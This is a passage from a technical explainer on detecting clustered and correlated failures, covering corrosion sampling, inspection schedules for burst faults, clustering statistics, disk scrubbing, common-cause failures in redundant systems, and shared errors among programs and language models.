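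Those intervals measure the uncertainty from having few readings. They apply to the uninspected metal only if it corrodes in the same way as the inspected metal, which is a large assumption and the first one Schneider listed. He had to estimate the condition of pipework that inspectors couldn't reach. Part of it ran hotter than the rest, so he doubled the corrosion rate there. The factor of two was an assumption, and he tested how sensitive the results were to it. The operator later attached permanent sensors to two other sections. In the most corroded part of one, the metal was thinning more slowly than Schneider had assumed. Those readings improved the forecast there but didn't test the factor of two.

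The estimate for Glegola's pipe has the same weakness. Suppose 5 metres of the pipe passes through wet ground and corrodes ten times as fast as the rest. A single randomly placed 13.5-metre excavation would miss that stretch about 94% of the time, and the fitted distribution would then not reflect it, even if the scanner took thousands of readings. Thirteen separate one-metre excavations would still miss it about 77% of the time.

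Benstock and Cegla (2017), in *Extreme value analysis (EVA) of inspection data and its uncertainties*, recommend extreme value analysis where access or cost rules out a full inspection, but accept that it can never be as good as one. *Guidelines for use of statistics for analysis of sample inspection of corrosion*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls for more industrial experience with the methodology before it enters any standard. An operator can gain some of that experience by predicting the depth of the deepest pit in a section it is about to replace, then cutting the section open and measuring the pit.

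## Detecting failures that come in bursts

An inspector who misses corrosion this year can find it next year, but a fault that lasts a few hours and then clears can be found only during those hours. Suppose a machine is faulty for 1% of a 730-hour month, in a single burst of 7.3 hours, and a technician checks it 91 times. Checking every 8 hours finds the fault with probability 7.3/8, or 91%. Checking at random times finds it with probability 1 − 0.99^91, or 60%. If the technician makes all 91 checks on one randomly chosen day, the burst has to overlap that day, and the probability drops to about (24 + 7.3)/730, or 4%.

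The schedule makes no difference if the same 438 minutes of trouble consist of separate one-minute faults at random times:

| When the 91 checks happen | One 7.3-hour burst | 438 one-minute faults |
|---|---|---|
| Every 8 hours | 91% | 60% |
| At random times in the month | 60% | 60% |
| All on one random day | 4% | 60% |

For bursts, the spacing of the checks matters as well as their number. A technician who knows the shortest burst worth finding can space the checks no further apart than its length. In this example, checking every 7.3 hours, or 100 times in the month, would be certain to find the burst. The advantage of even spacing shrinks as the bursts get shorter. If the 7.3 hours are split into four bursts at unrelated times, checks every 8 hours find at least one of them 65% of the time, only slightly more often than random checks would.

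Regular checks can also synchronize with a recurring fault, just as a regular grid can line up with damage. If the machine fails for 14.4 minutes at the same time every night, checks every 8 hours happen at the same three times each day and have a 3% chance of catching the fault. Checking at a random moment in each 8-hour shift finds the nightly fault about 60% of the time and the single long burst 79% of the time. Random timing is probably better for a technician who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect.

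### Finding clusters in inspection records

After some months of checks the technician has a record of failures and can test whether they cluster. The simplest test is the variance-to-mean ratio. Divide the record into equal pieces, such as days or squares of a plate, count the failures in each, and calculate

s² / x̄

where x̄ is the average count and s² is the sample variance. For Poisson counts the ratio is about 1, and clustering pushes it higher.

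If someone inspected all 25 squares of the corroded steel plate used earlier to illustrate adaptive sampling, they would find 4, 2 and 6 pits in three squares and none in the other 22. The mean is 0.48 and the variance is 2.09, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 4.4. Multiplying this ratio by 24, one less than the number of squares, gives 105. If the pits were scattered randomly, the result would exceed 36 only about one time in 20.

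The ratio doesn't depend on where the damaged squares are, so it would still be 4.4 if they were at opposite ends of the plate. It also can't reveal clustering in single pass-or-fail results, because when each unit scores 0 or 1, the ratio is always close to 1 − p, whatever the arrangement. The inspector therefore has to group the units and count the failures in each group.

Moran's I measures whether neighbouring places have similar counts:

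I = (N/W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of places, wᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j are neighbours and 0 if not, and W is the sum of all the wᵢⱼ. A pair of neighbours adds to the total if their counts are both above average or both below it, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. If the counts are in random order, the expected value is −1/(N − 1), slightly below zero.

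On the plate, 40 pairs of squares share a side. Each pair counts twice, so W is 80. The double sum comes to 38.3 and the sum on the bottom line to 50.2, which gives

I = (25/80) × (38.3/50.2) = 0.24

Moran's I would be −0.17 if the 4, 2 and 6 pits were in squares B2, D2 and C4, where none of them touch. The inspector can judge the observed value of 0.24 by comparing it with the values for every possible placement of the same three counts on the plate. Only 2.6% of placements give a value at least that high. That is fairly good evidence of clustering from three damaged squares, but it doesn't identify the cluster.

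### Searching for the worst window

A scan statistic identifies a cluster of failures by sliding a window along the record and finding where the window contains the most. Suppose a log shows 12 faults in 30 days, five of them within 72 hours. A 72-hour window should contain 1.2 faults on average. If an engineer had picked those 72 hours in advance, the chance of five or more faults would be 0.4%.

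But the engineer picked those three days because they looked bad. A month contains many overlapping 72-hour stretches, and the chance that at least one of them holds five of 12 randomly timed faults is about one in seven. Five faults in three days are therefore weak evidence of a burst. Six would be much stronger evidence, since that happens by chance only about 2% of the time.

Engineers rarely know how long a burst lasts, so they want to try windows of several lengths. The statistician Martin Kulldorff devised a likelihood ratio that puts them all on one scale. If a window contains c of the C failures in the record, and E is the number expected there, the ratio is

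(c/E)^c × ((C − c)/(C − E))^(C − c)

when c is greater than E, and 1 otherwise. It compares how well the record fits two assumptions, that the window has its own failure rate and that the rate is the same everywhere. For five faults in three days,

(5/1.2)^5 × (7/10.8)^7 ≈ 60

Four faults in one day, where E is 0.4, would score about 510, so the shorter window would be the stronger candidate. On a map, the windows are usually circles of different sizes.

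To correct for searching so many windows, a computer scatters the 12 faults at random over the 30 days, searches this artificial log in the same way as the real one, and records the highest ratio it finds. It does this 999 times. If 30 of the artificial logs have a maximum at least as high as the real log's, the p-value is 31/1,000, or about 3%. Because every log goes through the same search, the correction works however many windows there are and however much they overlap.

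E must account for how much inspection took place in the window. If a third of the month's checks happened in those three days, perhaps because someone was already worried, E is 4 rather than 1.2, and the ratio falls from 60 to 1.2. The extra inspection would then mainly explain the five faults.

### Watching for a burst as it happens

A scan looks back over a finished record. A cumulative sum chart is for an engineer who wants an alarm while the trouble is still going on. Express each reading as x, its distance from the normal average in standard deviations, and keep a running total:

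S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The allowance k makes the total drift back to zero while the process is healthy, and the chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, seven readings might go like this:

| Reading | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The chart signals on the seventh reading, although no single reading comes near the three standard deviations at which a Shewhart chart would signal. With these settings and independent, normally distributed readings, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 340 readings and takes about eight readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A chart that tests each reading separately, with the same false alarm rate, takes about 25.

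The chart works best on persistent problems. A burst that raises the average by one standard deviation and ends after four readings adds only about 2 to the total, so the chart will probably miss it.

The false-alarm rate depends on the readings being independent, and readings taken close together seldom are. A furnace that is slightly hot now will probably be slightly hot a minute from now, and the minute-by-minute error rate of an AI service may behave the same way. Suppose that each reading has a correlation of φ with the one before it, φ² with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the sum of n readings is then about

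nσ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

for large n. With φ = 0.5 the variance is three times what it would be for independent readings. A healthy process will therefore produce runs of high readings by itself, and the cumulative sum chart counts each reading in a run as fresh evidence. False alarms then come every few dozen readings instead of every 340.

Shewhart charts can also raise false alarms when successive readings are positively correlated. Engineers often estimate the standard deviation σ from the differences between successive readings, which have variance 2σ²(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between one reading and the next. With φ = 0.5, the estimate is only 71% of the true σ, so limits meant to be three standard deviations from the average are only 2.1 away. A healthy process then crosses them about once in 30 readings, compared with once in 370 if the readings were independent.

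The most direct fix is to set wider limits, using a long run of data from healthy operation, but the chart then takes longer to detect real faults. Another is to predict each reading from the one before and chart only the prediction error, x_t − φx_(t−1). If the model is right, these errors are independent and the ordinary limits work. But the model also predicts part of the fault. With φ = 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation appears in full in the first prediction error and at half its size in every later one.

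The engineer can also keep only every fourth reading, which cuts the correlation between neighbours from 0.5 to 0.06. But a short burst can then fall between two readings, as it could with the technician's schedule. With either method, the engineer should estimate φ from a period when the process was known to be healthy. Past bursts in the data would inflate φ, and the chart would then count similar bursts as normal variation.

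### Bursts of errors on hard disks

Hard disks are one of the better-measured cases of clustered failure because large storage systems log the position and date of every bad sector they find. A sector is a small block of data that a scratch, a speck of dirt or a badly executed write can make unreadable. The damage goes unnoticed until something tries to read the sector. Most large systems store enough redundant data across several disks to rebuild a lost sector, but if one disk fails while another has an undiscovered bad sector, the data in that sector may be lost. Storage systems therefore run a scrubber, a background program that reads the whole disk, typically every week or two, and repairs any bad sectors it finds.

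Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2007), in *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives*, examined 1.53 million disks and found that the errors are not independent and cluster in both space and time. About 3.5% of the disks developed at least one error. Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, in *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them*, studied the clustering in detail on about 47,000 of the disks with errors. Depending on the disk model, between 55% and 85% of disks had all of a year's errors within a single two-week period. Of the errors that had another error in the same two weeks, 20% to 60% had one less than ten sectors away. The Poisson distribution fitted the counts badly because a few disks had far more errors than it predicts.

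Errors close together on a disk had nearly always appeared within the same two weeks, so Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most disks suffer a single damaging event, such as a scratch, rather than gradual wear. The logs record when the system found an error, not when it occurred, so they can't show the timing more precisely. In the 2007 data, more than 80% of errors were logged within an hour of the previous one, but a scrubber reading neighbouring sectors one after another could produce that pattern even if the errors occurred days apart.

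### Staggered scrubbing

An ordinary scrubber reads the disk from beginning to end. If a scratch appears at a random moment, a two-week scrub takes a week on average to reach it. *A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing* (Oprea and Juels, 2010) proposed dividing the disk into regions of 128 MB, and each region into 128 segments of 1 MB. The scrubber reads the first segment of every region, then the second segment of every region, and so on. In the version that Schroeder and colleagues tested the same year, the scrubber reads the rest of a region as soon as it finds an error there.

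On a two-week cycle, the scrubber visits every region of the disk once every 2.6 hours. If a burst damages every segment in a region, the scrubber finds it within that time. If the burst damages four segments scattered through the region, the average wait is 2.8 days. If the four are side by side, however, the wait is 6.7 days, hardly better than the week that ordinary scrubbing takes. Staggering therefore helps with bursts that spread across a region, and many real bursts are much tighter than that, which may be one reason for the modest gains in both studies:

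| Study and comparison | What improves | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Oprea and Juels, staggering alone | Time with an undetected error | About 10% |
| Oprea and Juels, staggering and variable speed, against the best fixed speed | Time with an undetected error | At most 30% |
| Schroeder and colleagues, scrubs every 7 to 14 days | Average time to find an error | 10–20% |
| Schroeder and colleagues, best case | Average time to find an error | Up to 40% |
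| Schroeder and colleagues, assuming errors are unrelated in time | Average time to find an error | 2–5% |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the method works because errors cluster. Schroeder and colleagues kept each error's position but gave it a random time within the two weeks before its detection, and most of the gain disappeared. They considered random times unrealistic. When they instead gave nearby errors the same time, staggering combined with faster reading near an error did better than in the main results.

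Oprea and Juels also report that their best strategy improves on common schedules, such as one scrub a month or one a week, by a factor of two to 20. The same strategy beats the best fixed scrubbing speed by no more than 30%, so most of the larger improvement comes from choosing the right speed for each disk.

The best scrubbing speeds they found are uncertain. They had no raw data, so they reconstructed the pattern of errors from published graphs and simulated 100,000 disks. They also assumed that reading a disk wears it out, so their model recommends roughly one scrub a month for fragile disks and one every two days for robust ones. Schroeder and colleagues studied five large groups of disks at Google and found no link between how much a disk was read or written and how many errors it developed. If reading does little harm, there is less reason to scrub any disk slowly.

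The simulation also placed clusters anywhere on the disk with equal probability. In the field data, 20% to 50% of errors were in the first tenth of the disk, so a scrubber could reasonably scan that part more often.

Schroeder and colleagues tried two other methods. In both, the scrubber read the disk in the usual order until it found an error, then sped up, either for the next 128 MB or for the rest of the disk. Neither helped much, because the long delay comes before the first error is found. After that, an ordinary scrubber would soon read the neighbouring sectors anyway.

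Storage companies were slow to adopt staggered scrubbing because they expected jumping between regions to slow the disk down. Nobody used it in practice when Amvrosiadis, Oprea and Schroeder built a working version for *Practical Scrubbing*. They found that with more than 128 regions, it read at least as fast as a sequential scrubber. A sequential scrubber must wait for a full turn of the disk between reads, because the next sector has already passed under the head by the time the disk reports on the last one. Jumping to another region often takes less time than that.

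Later work has mostly focused on which disks to scrub more. In *Proactive error prediction to improve storage system reliability*, Mahdisoltani, Stefanovici and Schroeder (2017) use machine learning to predict errors, and report that adjusting the scrubber's speed to the predictions greatly reduces the average time to find an error. In *Scrub Unleveling*, Jiang, Huang and Zhou scrub risky disks more often and healthy ones less often, which takes almost 32% less scrubbing according to *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024), a tutorial on storage systems. The tutorial also describes Tier-Scrubbing, which uses the clustering of bad sectors to find high-risk areas within a disk.

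Errors also cluster in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that the wrong results often recur at regular positions in the output, every 2, 4, 8 or 16 places, depending on the faulty part and the type of number. An engineer who checks every 16th result could therefore see only correct results and miss all the corruption. Checking every 15th result avoids this, because the checks then cover every position in the pattern.

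*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two generations of Nvidia GPUs, reports that memory errors can come in persistent bursts when the hardware fails to contain them. Some faults also spread between GPUs. Of 2,987 errors on the links that connect them, 418 affected two or more GPUs.

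## Redundant systems and models that fail on the same inputs

A spare GPU is little use if the fault that disables the first one spreads to the spare. Yet engineers usually calculate the benefit of a backup by assuming that it fails independently of the main unit. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts, they multiply the two rates and expect both to fail together once in 10,000 attempts.

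Testing the pumps one at a time can't confirm that figure. Suppose an engineer starts each pump 10,000 times, on different days, and each fails 100 times. The second pump might always work when the first one fails, so that the pair never fails, or cold mornings might stop both, so that the pair fails as often as a single pump. The test records would look the same in either case. More tests of this kind would measure each pump's 1% failure rate more precisely, but the joint failure rate could still be anywhere between 0 and 1%.

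### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components through one shared cause, such as a cold morning or a bad batch of seals. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable both components, and that the rest occur independently. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

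With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, the probability that both pumps fail is about 0.0011, of which shared causes contribute 0.001 and independent ones 0.009², or 0.000081. If all failures were independent, it would be 0.0001. Shared causes produce more than nine-tenths of the double failures, even though they cause only a tenth of each pump's failures.

A third pump with the same weakness would barely help, because it would change only the independent part and not the 0.001. Halving β to 5% would cut the joint failure probability to about 0.0006. Removing a shared cause, for example by buying the pumps from different makers, is therefore often better than adding another copy.

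In the model, a shared cause disables every component whenever it occurs. This fits floods and power cuts better than software, where a difficult input may cause some programs to fail but not others.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Running the same program on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, since both copies have the bug. N-version programming tries to protect against bugs by having several teams write separate programs from one specification and taking a majority vote on the output. The reliability calculation again assumes that the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independence is unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

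Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. Its average over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Now choose two programs at random. On input x, they both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choices are independent. Averaging over the inputs gives the mean of θ², and since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean,

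P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. At the other extreme, some inputs defeat every program and the rest defeat none. The variance is then p(1 − p), the joint failure probability is p, and the second program is worthless. (Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives the intraclass correlation, with each input as a block and the programs as its units.)

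In every row of this table, the average program fails on 1% of inputs:

| Which inputs are difficult | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programs | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| One input in 10 defeats 10% of programs | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| One input in 50 defeats half of programs | 0.5% | 1% |
| One input in 80 defeats 80% of programs | 0.8% | 1.12% |
| One input in 100 defeats every program | 1% | 1% |

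In the second row, nine programs in ten handle even the difficult inputs correctly, but two programs still fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the fourth row, voting makes failure more likely because most programs are wrong on the difficult inputs and usually outvote the correct ones.

A variance can't be negative, so two programs drawn from the same population will, on average, fail together at least as often as independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function, and replaced the variance with the covariance between the two functions. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

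### Twenty-seven students and an anti-missile program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

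Each student program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

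About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight cases. Other students checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. So two programs with the same mistake may fail together often or rarely.

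The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several faults shared with other programs. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion was only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, and that anyone who relies on it should allow for coincident failures.

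### The same specification, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 random tests and were then tested on a million more cases.

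At least two programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too big when the points lie nearly in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

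The acceptance test had little chance of catching this. The average program failed on 387 cases per million, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 93% of the time. Even the worst program, which failed on 10,469 cases per million, had a 12% chance of passing.

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387.44 to 130.99. Of those groups, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy despite the shared faults.

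The published counts suggest that the benefit depends almost entirely on which programs are in the triple. They fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 cases. Of the possible triples, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18, and 46 more contain both members of a pair that shared ten other failures. Subtracting these leaves 11,844, which matches the reported number of triples with no failures. If so, a triple fails on all 419 cases when it contains at least two of the 18, and almost never fails otherwise.

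One bad program also accounts for much of the fall in the average. The program with 10,469 failures contributes 218 of the 387, and almost any two others outvote it on most of the cases it gets wrong. Without it, the average would be 173 for single programs and, under the same pattern, 123 for triples, so voting would remove slightly less than a third of the failures. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program from each configuration.

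### More problems and more programs

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was much broader, covering 224 contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. If program A fails F_A of T tests and program B fails F_B, they would share an average of F_A × F_B / T failures by chance. With ten tests, two failures for A and three for B, that is 0.6. If B fails both tests that A fails, the overlap is 2.3 standard deviations above chance.

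The average overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Part of that increase comes from the number of tests. The maximum score, for two programs with identical failures, is 3 on ten tests but about 4.4 on 20.6 tests, the average number of edge cases per problem. The observed averages are roughly 0.68 and 0.77 of those maximums. The chance figure also assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so a few hard tests would produce some overlap even between programs that have nothing else in common.

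Majority voting raised the probability that a program passes every test from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. That is less than half the gain that independence would have allowed:

| How the three programs differ | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same programming language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
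| All from the same style of prompt | 41% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models helps most, and changing the prompt hardly matters. But the strongest model alone reached a reliability of 0.98, slightly higher than the best mixed pair's 0.97. None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier systems. A manual check of the faults also showed that programs can look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same mistaken idea.

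Combining people with models may do more. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, took thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest site before language models were common, and added thousands by 14 models for the same three problems. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. On one problem, with programs that failed once in 10,000 cases on average, a second program reduced the failure rate by these factors:

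- two human programs: 168
- two model programs: about 3,300
- one of each: about 6,300
- two independent programs, in theory: 10,000

In some groups on that problem, the mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. On about three-quarters of the test cases, 43% of the human programs failed but only 2.5% of those by commercial models did, so the two populations tended to fail on different inputs. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On another problem, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, a mixed pair improved reliability by a factor of 407, whereas independent failures would give a factor of 100,000. Almeida and colleagues warn that the figures for the most reliable programs are unstable, because one remaining type of fault can dominate a small group and inflate the apparent gain.

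### Shared errors in language models' answers

People also use language models as backups for each other, by having several models vote on a question or having one model check another's work. The benefit depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, which researchers measure in different ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

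This baseline treats all wrong answers as equally attractive, which they rarely are. If most people who misread a question would choose option C, two models that misread it separately will probably choose C as well. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They look at all the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, and ask how often both give the same wrong answer. Their chance figure is

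[p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B − p_A p_B)] × h

where p_A and p_B are the two models' error rates and h is how often other models that are wrong on the same question choose the same answer. With error rates of 20% and 30% and h = 0.5, chance agreement is 6.8%. They then express the excess above chance as a share of the largest excess possible. If the models actually agreed 20% of the time, the score would be (0.20 − 0.068)/(1 − 0.068), or 0.14. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so the score still includes the effect of questions that are difficult for everyone.

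Buying a second model from a different provider removes only a small part of the shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the one leaderboard where they could check it. Average agreement on wrong answers was 27 to 30 points above chance, so models from different companies still shared many errors.

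Similar writing may be a better sign than a shared developer that two models will fail on the same inputs. Tieman and Markou collected models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's texts compressed together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. After adjusting for letter frequencies, they found that the most similar pairs had an average shared-failure score of 0.167 on the benchmarks, and the least similar pairs 0.086. The relationship held after they controlled for capability and similarity of meaning, and it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. But it was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 between textual difference and shared failure, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

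Studies disagree on whether more capable models share more failures. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, even when the models come from different companies, and cite similar work by Goel and colleagues. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures in programs written by stronger models were less correlated with failures in other models' programs. The different measures could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two weak models both miss the same 200 questions and give the same wrong answer on 100 of them, while two strong models both miss the same 50 and give the same wrong answer on 40. The rate of agreement on jointly missed questions is higher for the strong models, at 80% rather than 50%, but they share only 40 wrong answers rather than 100. The few questions that strong models miss may also be more likely to have a tempting wrong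 option or a mistake in the answer key. None of these studies tests that explanation directly, and multiple-choice questions differ from programming in other ways.

Forecasting results are even harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

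Some of the questions had been resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.77 on the full set. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the filter can miss leaked answers that only one or two models learned.

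A correlation near 0.8 also needs a baseline, which the study lacks. Both errors are measured against the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolve as yes, and two people each pick a probability at random between 10% and 90%, their errors have a correlation of about 0.82. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from another study. Correlations between pairs of individual forecasters on the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

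### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors can also harm people when organisations aren't using their models to back each other up. An applicant whom one employer rejects by mistake can normally try another. If all the employers use the same model, or models with the same blind spot, the second application is likely to fail too. Kleinberg and Raghavan named this problem algorithmic monoculture in 2021.

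Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were correct, since the firms were filling the same job and some applicants didn't suit it. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which monoculture benefits applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

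Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. If a model's mistake on a certain person depends on random choices during training, retraining with new random choices can help, and for some learning methods the chance that all the models fail shrinks exponentially as models are added. If the data contain nobody like that person, retraining doesn't help because every model has the same gap, and only more data makes such a gap less likely. For example, if one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a particular group, a random training sample of 1,000 applicants will miss the group 37% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time.

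### Measuring joint failure

To measure joint failure, a tester has to run both systems on the same inputs and record the result of each one, input by input. Separate pass rates aren't enough. Here is the record for two of Knight and Leveson's programs, numbers 3 and 20, which came from different universities:

| | Program 20 fails | Program 20 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program 3 fails | 325 | 1,972 |
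| Program 3 is correct | 611 | 997,092 |

Program 3 fails on 2,297 cases in a million and program 20 on 936, so independence predicts about two joint failures. There were 325. Program 3 is right 99.8% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time when program 20 has failed, which is when a backup matters. (This was the worst pair across the two universities, and many other pairs never failed together.)

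When running the backup takes a lot of resources, the tester can run it only on inputs that the main system got wrong. If the main system fails on 100 of 10,000 random inputs and the backup handles all 100 correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the backup's failure rate on such inputs. The joint failure rate is then probably below about 0.03%. Testing the backup on 100 ordinary inputs would not show how often it fails when the main system does. The calculation assumes that the 100 failures are independent of one another, so 100 failures from one prompt template would count as far fewer.

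The tester also needs a way to recognise correct answers without relying on the systems agreeing. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to test two programs by running both and accepting any output on which they match, but this method can't detect identical mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one language model marks another's answers. The marking model accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models.

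The inputs should come from actual use, because Eckhardt and Lee's variance depends on how often the difficult ones occur. A test set full of easy questions would make almost any backup look independent. It also helps to record each input's type and compare the systems within each type. If they fail together no more often than chance predicts on questions of similar difficulty, the overlap comes mostly from difficulty, and a backup built by a different method may be worth trying. The reason for the overlap doesn't matter, however, for predicting how often the whole system will fail.

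Random testing for joint failures becomes impractical for very reliable systems. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million cases. A tester would need to run about 300 million random cases without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

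## Testing software and AI models whose errors concentrate in certain inputs

Some of the faulty programs that coding agents wrote for the anti-missile problem passed 200 random tests because they failed only on a rare kind of input, such as three points lying nearly in a line. Many faults likewise appear only on inputs that resemble one another, so a tester may find these faults sooner by choosing tests that differ from each other.

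Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, sort failing inputs into three patterns, following earlier work by Chan and colleagues:

- Block: the failing inputs fill one or a few solid regions, as when a program miscalculates every large order with a large discount.
- Strip: they form a narrow band, often because a condition in the program has the wrong boundary.
- Point: they are scattered singly or in tiny groups, as when a program fails on every account number divisible by 997.

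In one example of a strip, a program takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and checks whether their sum is greater than 3 instead of 4. It fails whenever the sum is above 3 but no higher than 4. These inputs form a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the square of possible inputs. Random tests take about 29 attempts on average to hit the strip, and would take just as many if the same 3.5% were scattered as isolated points. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) and *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) both repeat the claim that strips and blocks are more common than points.

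### Spreading tests apart

Adaptive random testing is designed to use this pattern. Before each new test, the tester generates ten random candidates, measures the distance from each one to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. If the tests so far are (2, 2) and (8, 8), a candidate at (3, 2) is 1 unit from the nearest test, one at (5, 5) is 4.2 units away, and one at (9, 1) is 7.1 units away, so the tester runs (9, 1).

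Chen and colleagues compared this adaptive method with ordinary random testing on 12 small numerical programs, in which they had planted faults that affected 3 to 18 inputs in 10,000. The adaptive method reached the first failure with 34% to 52% fewer tests for nine programs and 11% fewer for another. For the other two it needed under 2% fewer, which is within the margin of error.

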